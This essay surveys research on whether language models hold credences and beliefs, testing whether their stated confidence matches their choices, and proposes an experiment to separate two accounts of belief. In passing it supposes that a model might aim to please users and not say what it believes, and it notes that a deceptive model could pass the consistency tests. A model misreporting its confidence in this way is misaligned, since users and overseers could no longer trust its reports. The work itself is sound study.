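Suppose two systems each have a credence of 0.4 in their best answer to a question. The first treats a wrong answer as a quarter as bad as a right answer is good, so its threshold for answering is 0.2 and it should guess. The second has the 0.8 threshold from the training example, so it should say it doesn't know.

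An investigator could not tell from the answers alone whether the first system was tolerant of errors or overconfident. We therefore cannot infer a model's beliefs from its assertions without knowing how it treats errors. Like the football pundit, a model may give its favourite answer without being prepared to rely on it.

### Whether a model has beliefs at all

So far we have assumed that AI systems have credences and preferences to measure. Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour and the behaviour is complex enough. On this view, the system's internal workings do not directly matter. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply ideas of this kind to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*.

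Wilder thinks it is useful to attribute beliefs to a system if its behaviour is coherent enough for us to infer what it will do from what it believes, wants and knows. Predictability is not enough, since a perfectly predictable system may have no beliefs. We also need a standard of rationality, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences could explain any behaviour. This approach suits the preference account, which defines belief by its role in choice. A Lockean can also use it, by taking a model's credences to be the probabilities that make the best sense of its choices and reports together.

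Representationalists, by contrast, hold that a believer must have an internal state that represents p and plays the right role in producing the believer's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world. Their main example is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate program that reads information from a network's internal activity. The probe classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that when researchers altered the internal record of a square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board.

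Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have stable dispositions to act, and they leave the question open. They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat, because slightly rewording a prompt can make a model behave very differently. One possible reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and does not always say what it believes. In that case the model could still have beliefs, but its stated confidence would be even less trustworthy.

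Since choices are hard to interpret, Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking for beliefs inside the model. They propose four conditions that an internal state should meet, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it should mostly be right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it should be logically consistent, or roughly obey the probability axioms, and give the same result when we rephrase a sentence.
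- Uniformity: the same method of reading it should work for different subjects, such as cities and plants.
- Use: the model should rely on it in producing its output.

A probe's accuracy alone is not enough to show that it has found a belief. Researchers re-examined probes that had reached more than 80% accuracy on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently picked up something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. To check whether a model uses a representation, researchers can alter it and see whether the model's output changes. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If it recommends a newspaper instead after researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, that is evidence that it was using the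 representation.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, test all four conditions. They find that large models are highly sensitive to truth, and that altering their internal activity along a direction found by a probe reliably changes their behavior. Training the probes on varied data gives a direction that works across subjects. Coherence is only moderate, and larger models may not fix this, since *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that consistency does not improve with size alone. Further training on code and mathematics improves consistency but also leads to more logical failures.

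These results make it more plausible that models have beliefs, but they do not support one account over the other. None of the four conditions involves a threshold or a preference, so a state could meet all of them whether believing something means being highly confident of it or taking it as given.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that probes cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. Accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, even without believing it. They think belief stays the same across contexts while acceptance varies with the practical stakes, so we need to observe behaviour in many situations to tell them apart. The advice is good, but their interpretation of the behaviour assumes that the preference account is wrong. Suppose a model relies on a claim when little is at stake and checks it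 when an error would be serious. Friedman and Duede would take this as a sign that the model merely accepted the claim. On the 2005 definition, the model may have believed the claim and then lost the belief. Ross and Schroeder could say that it still has the belief but has overridden its disposition to rely on it.

Some sceptics deny that models could have beliefs because models only predict the next token. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a false belief is defective, whereas a false internal state that helps a model predict text serves the purpose of its training. They conclude that a model trained only on prediction generally has no beliefs, but that further training for truthfulness can provide them. Herrmann and Levinstein put less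 weight on the goal of training, since evolution selected humans for reproduction and we still track the truth in some areas.

A better sceptical reply is that human writing is full of people stating probabilities, weighing risks and making bets, so a model that has learned from this writing might produce similar reports and choices without having any state that works like a credence. Keeling and Street make a similar point about spatial reasoning, which might be explained by credences or by statistical patterns in language. They think it is plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive.

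An interpretationist can answer that patterns which produce coherent choices in unfamiliar situations are enough for having credences. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss a similar dispute about meaning. They defend the idea that a model's new sentences can inherit their meaning from human writing, as a photocopy does, but argue that it has trouble explaining how models introduce new names for new things. One solution is to attribute intentions to the models. For credences, the most persuasive answer to the sceptic would combine internal and behavioural evidence. If altering one internal state changed a model's reported probability and changed its choices to match, on problems unlike those in its training text, imitation would be a much less plausible explanation.

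### The model, the conversation or the persona

What counts as a credence or preference also depends on what the believer is supposed to be. Wilder asks whether it is the trained network, the network with a particular set of instructions, or the network with a whole conversation as context. Personas raise a similar question. If a model gives a project a 0.3 chance of success when a user tells it to play a gloomy investor and 0.7 when told to play a cheerful one, the two personas might be separate agents that run on the same network. Alternatively, a single agent with its own opinion might be playing both, in which case the conflict between the answers might show that it is incoherent.

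Goldstein and Levinstein consider the idea that each conversation is a separate agent, so that one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another is writing. This would explain much of the instability, but it would also make some tests that compare conversations meaningless. If a model states a probability of 0.9 in one conversation and bets as if it were 0.5 in another, neither agent has contradicted itself. Similarly, if one agent believes p and another believes q, conjunction closure does not require either to believe their conjunction.

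A test that uses separate contexts has to treat the believer as something those contexts share. The natural choice is the network together with a fixed set of instructions and background information, so that only the final question differs. This suits the Lockean account, since the network could have the same credence in p in both contexts. It suits the preference account less well, because there belief also depends on the options and questions under consideration, which can differ between conversations. A model could then believe p when it only has to summarise a report, but not when it has to decide whether to act on the report, even if its credence in p were the same in both conversations.

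## Testing whether one credence lies behind a model's reports and choices

Suppose a model recommends testing a patient for kidney disease. If it treats a missed case and an unnecessary test as equally bad, the recommendation suggests that its credence in disease is above 0.5. If it treats a missed case as nine times as bad, the stakes threshold is only 0.1, so a credence of 0.15 would be enough. We can't tell from the recommendation alone which is the case.

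Yamin and colleagues avoid this problem with two conditions on reports and choices that apply whatever the model's preferences are, as long as those preferences stay the same across cases.

### Two conditions that hold whatever the utilities are

The method needs cases in which the investigator knows the truth, such as patients with a recorded diagnosis. For each case, the model states a probability in one context and chooses an action in another. The investigator then asks whether a roughly rational agent could have made these choices if the stated probabilities were its credences.

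A roughly rational agent need not always choose the best action. It chooses each action with some probability, and sets these probabilities to maximise

(average expected utility of its actions) − (a cost that depends on the probabilities).

The cost can represent indecision, wants that the investigator can't observe, or reluctance to depart from a default way of behaving. With one common choice of cost, an agent chooses the better of two actions about 73% of the time when the difference between them is 1 unit of utility. The utilities can take any values but must depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Without this restriction, we could explain any choice by saying that the model likes to diagnose patients who fit that description.

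Any such agent meets both conditions, which we can call independence and monotonicity. Independence means that once we know the agent's credence, learning its choice gives us no further evidence about the truth. This holds because the agent's information about a patient affects its choice only through its credence. If the agent has the same credence that each of two patients is ill, it is equally likely to diagnose either of them, even if only one is ill.

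Suppose a model states a probability of 0.7 for each of 100 patients, and 70 of them are ill. It diagnoses 50 of the patients, of whom 45 (90%) are ill, and clears the other 50, of whom 25 (50%) are ill. In a large enough sample, no set of utilities could explain this difference if the model's credence were 0.7 for every patient, so the model is using information in its choices that it leaves out of its reports.

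Monotonicity means that a higher credence in illness must shift the agent's choices towards actions that are better when the patient is ill. With two actions, this means that the agent must not diagnose less often as its credence rises. With more actions, let d be the utility of an action if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is well, and let m(p) be the average value of d among the agent's choices when its credence is p. Monotonicity then means that m(p) must not fall as p rises. Suppose d is 1 for diagnosing, 0.4 for deferring and 0 for clearing the patient. At a credence of 0.3, the agent diagnoses 10% of the time, defers 30% and clears 60%, so m is 0.22. At 0.6, the shares are 40%, 40% and 20%, so m is 0.56.

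To see why m cannot fall, compare the agent's behaviour at two credences, p and p′. At p, it does at least as well with its actual mixture of actions as it would with the mixture it uses at p′, and the reverse is true at p′. When we add these two inequalities, the costs cancel and leave

(p′ − p) × (m(p′) − m(p)) ≥ 0.

So if p′ is higher than p, m(p′) is at least as high as m(p). The investigator doesn't know the values of d, but can search for values that satisfy this condition. If there are none, the stated probabilities cannot be the credences of a roughly rational agent.

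Neither condition is enough alone. A model that chose its reports and actions at random would satisfy independence, because its actions would carry no information. The model with 100 patients could satisfy monotonicity by diagnosing more often when it stated higher probabilities, but it would still violate independence.

Together, the conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. If a model's data satisfy both, we can imagine an agent whose credences equal the model's stated probabilities, and who chooses each action as often as the model does at each stated probability. Monotonicity guarantees that some utilities and some cost make these frequencies optimal for the agent. Independence guarantees that the agent's choices would also relate to the truth in the same way as the model's. The agent would therefore produce the same pattern of reports, choices and outcomes as the model, so the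 data could not rule it out without further assumptions about utilities.

Passing both tests doesn't prove that the model has the credences it reports. Yamin and colleagues say that a pass is closer to a failure to falsify the reports, and that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass. Even a model that simply halved every credence before reporting it would pass, because its reports would still separate the cases exactly as its credences do, and would still rise as its credences rose. Yet it would report a credence of 0.9 as 0.45. This matters for the Lockean account, on which belief depends on whether a credence is above a particular level.

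### The medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four diagnostic tasks. The tasks on structural heart disease and diabetes used patients from real records, while those on fever and on crying in infants used probability models built by an expert in paediatrics. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

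All 16 combinations of model and task failed the independence test, even after the stated probabilities were rescaled to match the actual rates of illness. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers trained one program to predict the diagnosis from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from both the stated probability and the model's action. If the reports had contained everything the model used, knowing the action would not have improved the predictions.

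| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from knowing the action | Tasks with strictly monotone choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The gaps were small on average for the stronger models, but they varied by task. On heart disease, knowing the action reduced the error by about 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek R1. On diabetes, it made almost no difference for any model except Llama, where it reduced the error by about 30%.

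The models did better on monotonicity. In 9 of the 16 combinations, choices shifted strictly in the right direction as the stated probability rose. In six more, including all four for diabetes, the data were compatible with monotone choices but did not show a clear shift at every step. Only Llama on the fever task violated the condition. Even a model that never changed its behaviour would satisfy the weak form of monotonicity.

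Llama's results on infant crying show how the two conditions differ. Of the 16 combinations, this one had both the clearest monotone shift and the strongest remaining link between action and truth. Llama's choices shifted in the right direction with its stated probabilities, but those probabilities left out much of the information behind the choices.

A model can fail the independence test without concealing anything or lacking a credence, because its reports may be imprecise. When the researchers repeated the same question, the stated probabilities varied with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that one patient is ill and 0.4 that another is, but reports 0.5 for both. If it diagnoses only the first, its choices carry information that its reports lack, even though the same credence lies behind the report and the diagnosis for each patient. The independence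 test treats each report as an exact reading of the credence. An investigator needs more than one reading to find out whether a common credence lies behind imprecise reports.

### Inferring one credence from sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treat a model's degree of belief as a hidden number, z, that each of its answers reflects imperfectly. If the model has something like a credence, one value of z per case should be enough to predict its answers to many different questions about that case.

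The cases came from three domains, with 500 in each. One was the decision whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. Another was the party game Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them are secretly on the werewolves' side. The model read a game transcript as one player saw it and judged whether another player was a werewolf. In the third, the model read about a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

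For each case, the researchers asked 16 questions in separate contexts. Three asked for a probability, one as a number, one as a verbal grade from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among ranges. The other 13 asked for decisions. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to recommend the kidney test, and the other 12 stated the stakes in three ways at four levels.

| Instructed threshold | Cost of missing a true case, relative to a false alarm | Gain from a bet that risks 1 point |
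|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 times | 2 points |
| 20% | 4 times | 4 points |
| 10% | 9 times | 9 points |
| 5% | 19 times | 19 points |

An agent that maximises expected utility, and cares only about the stated costs and points, should make the same decision across each row.

The statistical model that connects z to decisions is simple. Each decision question has a threshold t, which the researchers estimate from the model's behaviour instead of taking it from the instructions, and a number b above 0 that measures how sharply the model responds to the threshold. If we write odds(z) for z/(1 − z), then

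odds of acting = (odds(z) / odds(t))ᵇ.

When z equals t, the model is as likely to act as not. If t is 0.1 and z is 0.2, the odds for z are 2.25 times the odds for t. The model then acts 69% of the time if b is 1 and 92% of the time if b is 3. The formula assumes monotonicity, because it makes action more likely as z rises. The researchers fix the scale of z by assuming that z equals the average probability the model would state.

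They fitted these quantities on most of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each test case, they estimated z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. To score the predictions, they took pairs of cases in which the model gave different answers and measured how often the predictions ordered them correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

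The researchers also tested whether the predictions carried over to new situations. They estimated the general pattern from two of the three ways of stating the stakes and predicted decisions under the third. They did the same across domains, for example using kidney disease and Werewolf to predict decisions about experiments. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models, even when both the wording and the domain were new, but for weaker models they were much worse than predictions fitted to the same setting.

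The researchers also tried using two hidden numbers per case instead of one, and a more flexible relation between z and the answers. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions. The result for the second number is the most direct evidence for a single credence, because adding it should have helped if the reports and decisions came from different sources.

Asking all 16 questions may not be necessary. For the best models, the single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Stated confidence is therefore a good but imperfect measure of whatever guides these models' decisions. It is a much poorer measure for weak models.

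### Following the stated stakes

A model's choices can be predictable even when they don't follow the instructions. Suppose a model accepts a bet only when z is above 0.6, although the odds make the bet favourable whenever z is above one third. Its choices still depend on one number, but it will reject some bets that are favourable by its own stated probability.

Weaker models often behaved in this way. Their estimated thresholds differed from the instructed ones and varied across the three ways of stating the same stakes. Many needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take an equivalent action described differently. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could make this reasonable. These differences were largely absent in the strongest models, whose estimated thresholds were closest to the instructed ones. The researchers conclude that even a less capable model can usefully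 be described as having degrees of belief, though it may not hold them as probabilities it can use in a rule.

The instructed thresholds also help to detect the distortion that the independence and monotonicity tests would miss. If a model halved its credences before reporting them but followed instructions correctly, then a model told to act at 20% would act once its credence reached 0.2. It would report that credence as 0.1, so its estimated threshold would be 0.1 instead of 0.2. The match between instructed and estimated thresholds in the strongest models is evidence that the credences they report are on roughly the same scale as the credences they act on. The test would miss this distortion only if a model misapplied its instructions in the same way that it distorted its reports.

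Two considerations count against the objection that z measures something other than belief, such as how alarming a patient's profile sounds. An impression of alarm would not by itself lead a model to act when the threshold is 10% but not when it is 20%, and it would be surprising if a pattern learned from medical cases and party games also fitted predictions about experiments. A separate problem is that the prompts asked for reasoning before each answer, so a capable model told to act if the probability is at least 20% could write down an estimate and compare it with 20%. This would show that the model can act on a credence when a prompt practically explains how, but not that credences guide its ordinary behaviour. The bets and relative costs are a better test because the model has to work out the threshold itself, but they still state the stakes plainly.

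The reasoning also affects the credence. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain. They sampled five pieces of reasoning per case and asked for a probability five times after each. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If the reasoning leads to 0.4 in one run and 0.6 in another, the model may act on a different credence in each. Answers that followed different reasoning had some value in predicting one another, but answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better.

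This gives another possible explanation for the failures of independence in the medical tasks. The model gave the probability and the decision in separate contexts, so the two answers may have followed different reasoning. Smolin and Wilder checked how much the decisions still revealed about the truth once they knew z, and found that the average remaining link was below 5% in relative terms for highly capable models. This result is encouraging but not directly comparable with the earlier one, because they used a different measure and estimated z partly from the decisions themselves, which makes it easier for z to capture the information in those decisions.

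### Bets against the model's own forecasts

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured each model's confidence by the probability it stated and by its next-token probabilities for a one-letter answer. Separately, they showed the model a market probability for the same question and asked it to bet from an imaginary $100.

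If the market probability of "yes" is m, a bet on "yes" at fair market odds has a stakes threshold of m. A model that wants to win should therefore bet on "yes" if its credence is above m and on "no" if its credence is below m. The best size for the bet depends on the utilities. The researchers told the model either to maximise its expected money, which means betting everything on the favoured side, or to maximise the expected logarithm of its money. With the logarithm and a credence c above m, the best fraction to bet on "yes" is

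(c − m) / (1 − m).

With a market probability of 0.454 and a credence of 0.554, this is 0.1/0.546, so the model should bet about $18.30.

In every version of the experiment, each model bet on the side its confidence favoured at most 79% of the time. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet against their own stated or measured confidence in a majority of cases. When the goal was to maximise the logarithm, most models' bets were, on average, further from the best bet than a bet of zero would have been. Errors in arithmetic cannot explain all of this, since most of the models bet correctly on a fair coin when the market gave heads a probability of 0.25.

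The models mostly chose the same side of a bet whether they were maximising money or its logarithm. So something fairly stable guided their bets, but it was not the confidence the researchers had measured.

The experiment's design may partly explain this. The models gave their forecasts without seeing the market probability, which is evidence about the answer, and the betting prompt told them to form their own estimate. A model might therefore have had a different credence when it placed the bet. But if it only moved its estimate part of the way towards the market, it would still have bet on the same side. The betting prompt printed in the paper also contains only one worked example, a bet on "yes", whereas the coin prompt has one for each side. A model that imitated the example would bet on "yes" too often. Random variation in the forecasts could explain some contradictions when a forecast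 was close to the market, but not why a model would bet on the wrong side most of the time.

Pal and colleagues also tested whether confidence affects how models respond to criticism. After a model answered a question, they told it that the answer was wrong and recorded whether it changed its answer. A model that acts on its confidence should keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency and −1 is the exact opposite, GPT-4o scored 0.84 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions when its confidence was measured by next-token probabilities, which means it tended to give in more readily when it was more confident. GPT-4o did well on this test but poorly on betting, which suggests that consistency in one kind of action is not a reliable guide to consistency in another.

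Good calibration did not reliably show which measure of confidence would match a model's actions either. Stated probabilities were almost as well calibrated as a measure based on how often a model repeated its answer, but on average they matched its actions less well. Pal and colleagues suggest two explanations, and think both are probably partly right. The measures of confidence may miss the credence the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed credence across situations. Smolin and Wilder's results favour the first explanation for the strongest models they tested, since a single number predicted all of those models' answers. They do not rule out the second explanation for the older models that placed these bets.

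### Changing the confidence and watching the choice

All these experiments look for correlations between reports and choices. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried to show that confidence causes the choices. They used a simpler decision, whether to answer a question or abstain.

The researchers first gave each model 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers and no option to abstain. They recorded the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. In a separate context, they showed the model its answer and asked it to grade its confidence in words, from "no chance" to "almost certain". They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. They warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had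 one.

GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. The probability it had given its answer in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second. This probability was about ten times as strong a predictor as the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant information on Wikipedia, or the strongest measure of the question's wording and topic. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when the probability was about 77%.

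To test for causation, the researchers altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They chose 25 questions on which the model strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and 25 on which it only slightly favoured an answer. They calculated the difference between its average internal activity on the two sets, then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 new questions. The unaltered model abstained 28.2% of the time. At the strongest settings, it abstained 66.5% of the time when they pushed its activity towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when they pushed it towards high confidence.

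This shows that the altered activity controls abstention, but it is less clear that it represents confidence. The researchers selected the questions by comparing the probability of answering with the probability of abstaining, so the activity may instead reflect a general inclination to answer. They estimate that 67% of the effect came from shifting probability from the abstain option to the answers. But Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option had more probability than any answer. The link between that shift and abstention was therefore partly built into the measure. The evidence for a credence would be stronger if the same alteration also changed the confidence Gemma reported when it could not abstain.

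In the last part of the study, the prompt told the model to answer only if its confidence was above a stated level, from 0% to 100%. Abstention rose with the level, and the model's confidence in the first round still predicted its choices. But the models did not follow the instruction exactly. When GPT-4o's measured confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at an instructed level of only about 46%. DeepSeek weighted its own confidence and the instructed level about equally, while GPT-4o weighted its confidence 1.8 times as heavily as the level. Gemma hardly responded to the original prompt, so the researchers chose a more effective one from 20 rewordings.

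The study also casts some doubt on the idea of a single credence. The graded confidence and the answer probability were only weakly correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4). Each helped predict abstention in all four models even after controlling for the other, although the graded confidence was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers could recover information about both measures from Gemma's internal activity just before it answered, and neither measure added much to what that activity already contained. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures are incomplete readings of a richer internal state.

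That state may have more than one dimension, and then no single number could capture all of it. This is consistent with the finding that one number was enough for kidney disease, Werewolf and experiments. A person may also have several feelings that affect whether to answer, such as how familiar a question seems and how well an answer fits, and still settle on one degree of confidence when deciding what to do. But because the state may have several dimensions, an investigator should not treat next-token probabilities and stated confidence as interchangeable measures of credence.

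In a later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) uses a similar choice between answering and abstaining, and argues that a model's reported confidence follows its commitment to an answer more closely than the chance that the answer is correct. If so, agreement between reports and choices could mislead us into thinking that a model answers because it is confident, when it might say it is confident because it is inclined to answer.

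There is also evidence that models fail to use their informative confidence reports when wrong answers carry a high penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds that models mostly keep answering in such cases, and score far worse than they would if they simply abstained whenever their stated confidence was too low. For example, if the penalty for a wrong answer is nine times the reward for a right one, a model with a stated confidence of 0.6 should abstain.

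### Stronger and weaker models

The studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different models on different tasks. In most of the studies, a model's choices are somewhat related to its confidence. The results differ in how much of the relevant information the model's reports contain, and in whether it acts at the level of confidence that the stakes require.

Smolin and Wilder give the clearest evidence that both improve with capability, because they asked nine models the same questions. In the weakest models, the link between z and action was noisy. In models of intermediate strength, the link was more definite, but the thresholds depended on the wording. The strongest models came close to acting on a single probability at the instructed threshold. In the medical results, Llama 4 Scout's reports left out the most information, which roughly fits this pattern,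 but there was no steady improvement across the other three models. GPT-5's average gap was only slightly smaller with high reasoning than with minimal reasoning.

Even a strong model can be consistent at some tasks and not others. GPT-4o's confidence predicted when it would abstain and when it would give in to criticism, but not which way it would bet. Pal and colleagues found only a moderate relation between how well models performed a task and how consistently they acted on their confidence in it. A model's reports can also match its actions without fitting together as probabilities. In the medical experiments, models that did well on independence and monotonicity did not necessarily do well when Yamin and colleagues checked their probabilities against one another.

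The improvement could mean that stronger models have more definite credences than weaker ones, or that they have similar credences but are better at expressing them and following instructions about them. The intermediate models give some support to the second explanation, since one number predicted their choices fairly well even when they misapplied the thresholds. The low scores of the weakest models are harder to interpret. These models may have no common credence, or they may have one that has little influence on what they say and do.

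### Why the results fit both accounts of belief

The Lockean account and the 2005 version of the preference account both assume that a believer has credences, and the experiments support this assumption. If nothing like a credence guided a model's choices, neither account would apply to it. It is now reasonable to say that something like a credence guides the choices of the strongest models, at least on decisions with clearly stated stakes.

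But the results do not show which account of outright belief is right. Suppose a model's credence that a patient does not have kidney disease is 0.93, so its credence in disease is 0.07. It should not recommend a test if the prompt sets the minimum probability of disease for testing at 10%, but it should if the prompt sets the minimum at 5%. A Lockean with a threshold of 0.9 would say that in both cases the model believes the patient does not have the disease. On the preference account, the model can have this belief only when the minimum is 10%. When the minimum is 5%, it prefers to test, but it would prefer not to given that the patient does not have the disease, so it lacks the belief.

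Both accounts therefore predict the same credence and the same two recommendations. They differ only on whether the model has lost a belief between the two prompts. None of these experiments included questions about what the models believed outright or what they would choose on the supposition that the patient was healthy.

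## A test that tells the two accounts apart

An experiment has to include both of those questions to tell the two accounts apart. Nobody appears to have run one, so the protocol below is built from the definitions. It borrows the matched payoffs that Smolin and Wilder used. Another part is similar to the method in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies a Lockean threshold to models and tests how stable their beliefs are under further suppositions.

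### The protocol

Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's files, and let p be the claim that last night's backup is complete. The agent has read logs that support p. It can delete an older copy now, which frees some space, or keep it until somebody has checked the backup. The investigator proceeds as follows:

1. Write one opening that contains the agent's role, the logs, the two options and their payoffs. Put each later question to a fresh copy of this opening, so that no answer can influence another.
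2. In some copies, ask for the probability that the backup is complete. Vary the wording and average the answers.
3. In other copies, ask the agent to write the day's entry in an activity log. Record whether it states flatly that the backup is complete, hedges, or adds instructions in case it is not.
4. In others, ask it to choose between deleting the old copy and keeping it.
5. Ask for the same choice after the words "suppose that the backup is complete".
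6. Repeat everything with different payoffs, and once with no payoffs at all.

The accounts disagree only about whether the agent believes p, so the test needs a sign of belief that is independent of both definitions. The log entry is one such sign, but it is imperfect because a system can assert things it does not believe. A second sign would help, such as whether the agent relies on p in an unrelated task later in the same conversation.

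Writing the log entry is also a choice that can do harm. If a false entry could lead a colleague to delete the old copy, the agent would have more reason to hedge when the data are more valuable, whatever it believes. The opening should therefore say that nobody will use the log to decide about the old copy. Then making the data more valuable increases the harm from a wrong deletion without changing the harm from a false entry.

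The investigator must also ask the agent for its probability of p again at every level of stakes, because a prompt that mentions a disastrous loss might make the agent less confident of p, and then a Lockean would also expect it to hedge.

### Credence 0.95 at different stakes

Suppose the agent's credence in p is 0.95 at every level and the Lockean threshold is fixed at 0.9. Deleting the old copy gains 1 if the backup is complete and loses the amount in the first column if it is not. Keeping the copy is worth 0.

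| Loss if p is false | Stakes threshold | Expected value of deleting | Choice | Choice given p | Lockean account | Preference account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Delete | Delete | Believes p | Believes p |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Delete | Delete | Believes p | Believes p |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0 | Indifferent | Delete | Believes p | Does not |
| 99 | 0.99 | −4.00 | Keep | Delete | Believes p | Does not |

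On the Lockean account, the agent facing a loss of 99 still has the belief, but it is not safe enough to act on. On the preference account, the agent no longer has the belief once the loss reaches 19. If the log entry is a good sign of belief, a Lockean expects the same flat statement in all four rows, while a defender of the preference account expects the agent to start hedging at about the point where its two choices begin to differ.

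The prediction of belief at low stakes depends on what else the agent is considering. If it also takes seriously that the old copy might hold the only record of a lawsuit, a loss of 4 might become 400 on that supposition, and supposing p would change a conditional preference. The opening should leave out complications like this.

The investigator can estimate the Lockean threshold from the version with no payoffs, by testing many claims with different credences and checking whether there is a level at which flat statements become common. This estimate doesn't depend on the results the threshold has to predict, which partly answers the worry that some threshold would fit any results.

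A claim p with a credence of 0.85 gives the opposite contrast. With a loss of 4, deleting has an expected value of 0.25, so the agent deletes whether or not it supposes p. The agent can then count as believing p on the preference account, but not on the Lockean account with a threshold of 0.9. This contrast is weaker evidence because the agent may have other preferences that change when it supposes p. If it prefers to hedge in the log at 0.85 but would state p flatly given p, it does not believe p on the preference account either.

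### Two claims at 0.95

For the conjunction case, let q be a claim unrelated to the backup, such as that a supplier has received a payment. The agent has a credence of 0.95 in each claim and treats them as independent, so its credence in "p and q" is 0.9025. The Lockean threshold is now 0.92. A Lockean predicts that the agent believes p and believes q but does not believe "p and q".

By Weatherson's closure theorem, the preference account never allows this combination while the agent is considering all three propositions. Asking about the conjunction is enough to make it salient. What the agent believes instead depends on the stakes. Suppose it can take a bet that gains 1 if both claims are true.

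| Bet on "p and q" | Value of accepting | Value given p | Lockean account | Preference account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | – | – | p, q, but not both together | p, q and both together |
| Loses 4 if either is false | 0.51 | 0.75 | p, q, but not both together | p, q and both together |
| Loses 12 if either is false | −0.27 | 0.35 | p, q, but not both together | None of the three |

With no bet, the agent believes the conjunction on the preference account because its credence of 0.9025 is above 1/2 and nothing practical depends on the conjunction. With a possible loss of 12, the agent declines the bet but would accept it given p, so it does not believe p. For the same reason, it does not believe q. These predictions assume that p, q and their conjunction are salient and that the negation of the conjunction is not. If the negation is also salient, supposing it lowers the credence in each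 of p and q to about 0.487, and the account implies that the agent believes neither, whatever the stakes.

A practical difficulty is that the conjunction's probability, 0.9025, is very close to the threshold, 0.92. If an agent's stated probabilities varied from one answer to the next with a standard deviation of 0.1, even the average of 100 answers would have a standard error of 0.01, more than half the gap between the two.

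A longer list gives a clearer contrast. If an agent has credence 0.95 in each of ten independent claims, its credence that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. This is far below any plausible Lockean threshold but still above 1/2, so the preference account implies that an agent with nothing at stake believes that all ten are true. With 14 claims the credence falls to about 0.488, and the account implies that the agent believes none of the 14. If an agent flatly stated each of ten claims but would not say that all ten were true, it would be behaving as a Lockean expects.

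### What could spoil it

An agent that dislikes risk may keep the old copy even when the loss is only 4, and the formula for the stakes threshold would then give the wrong prediction. This is a smaller problem than it may seem, because the preference account concerns the agent's actual preferences, whatever produced them. If the agent keeps the copy but would delete it given p, it lacks the belief on that account, even if it declines the bet only because it dislikes risk. The investigator should therefore rely on the pair of choices rather than the formula.

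Framing is harder to deal with. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, weaker models responded differently to equivalent statements of the stakes, so each level of stakes needs several wordings. An agent might also take the supposition "suppose that the backup is complete" as a hint that it is, or as a sign that someone doubts it. One check is to add a supposition that is irrelevant to the decision and see whether the choice changes.

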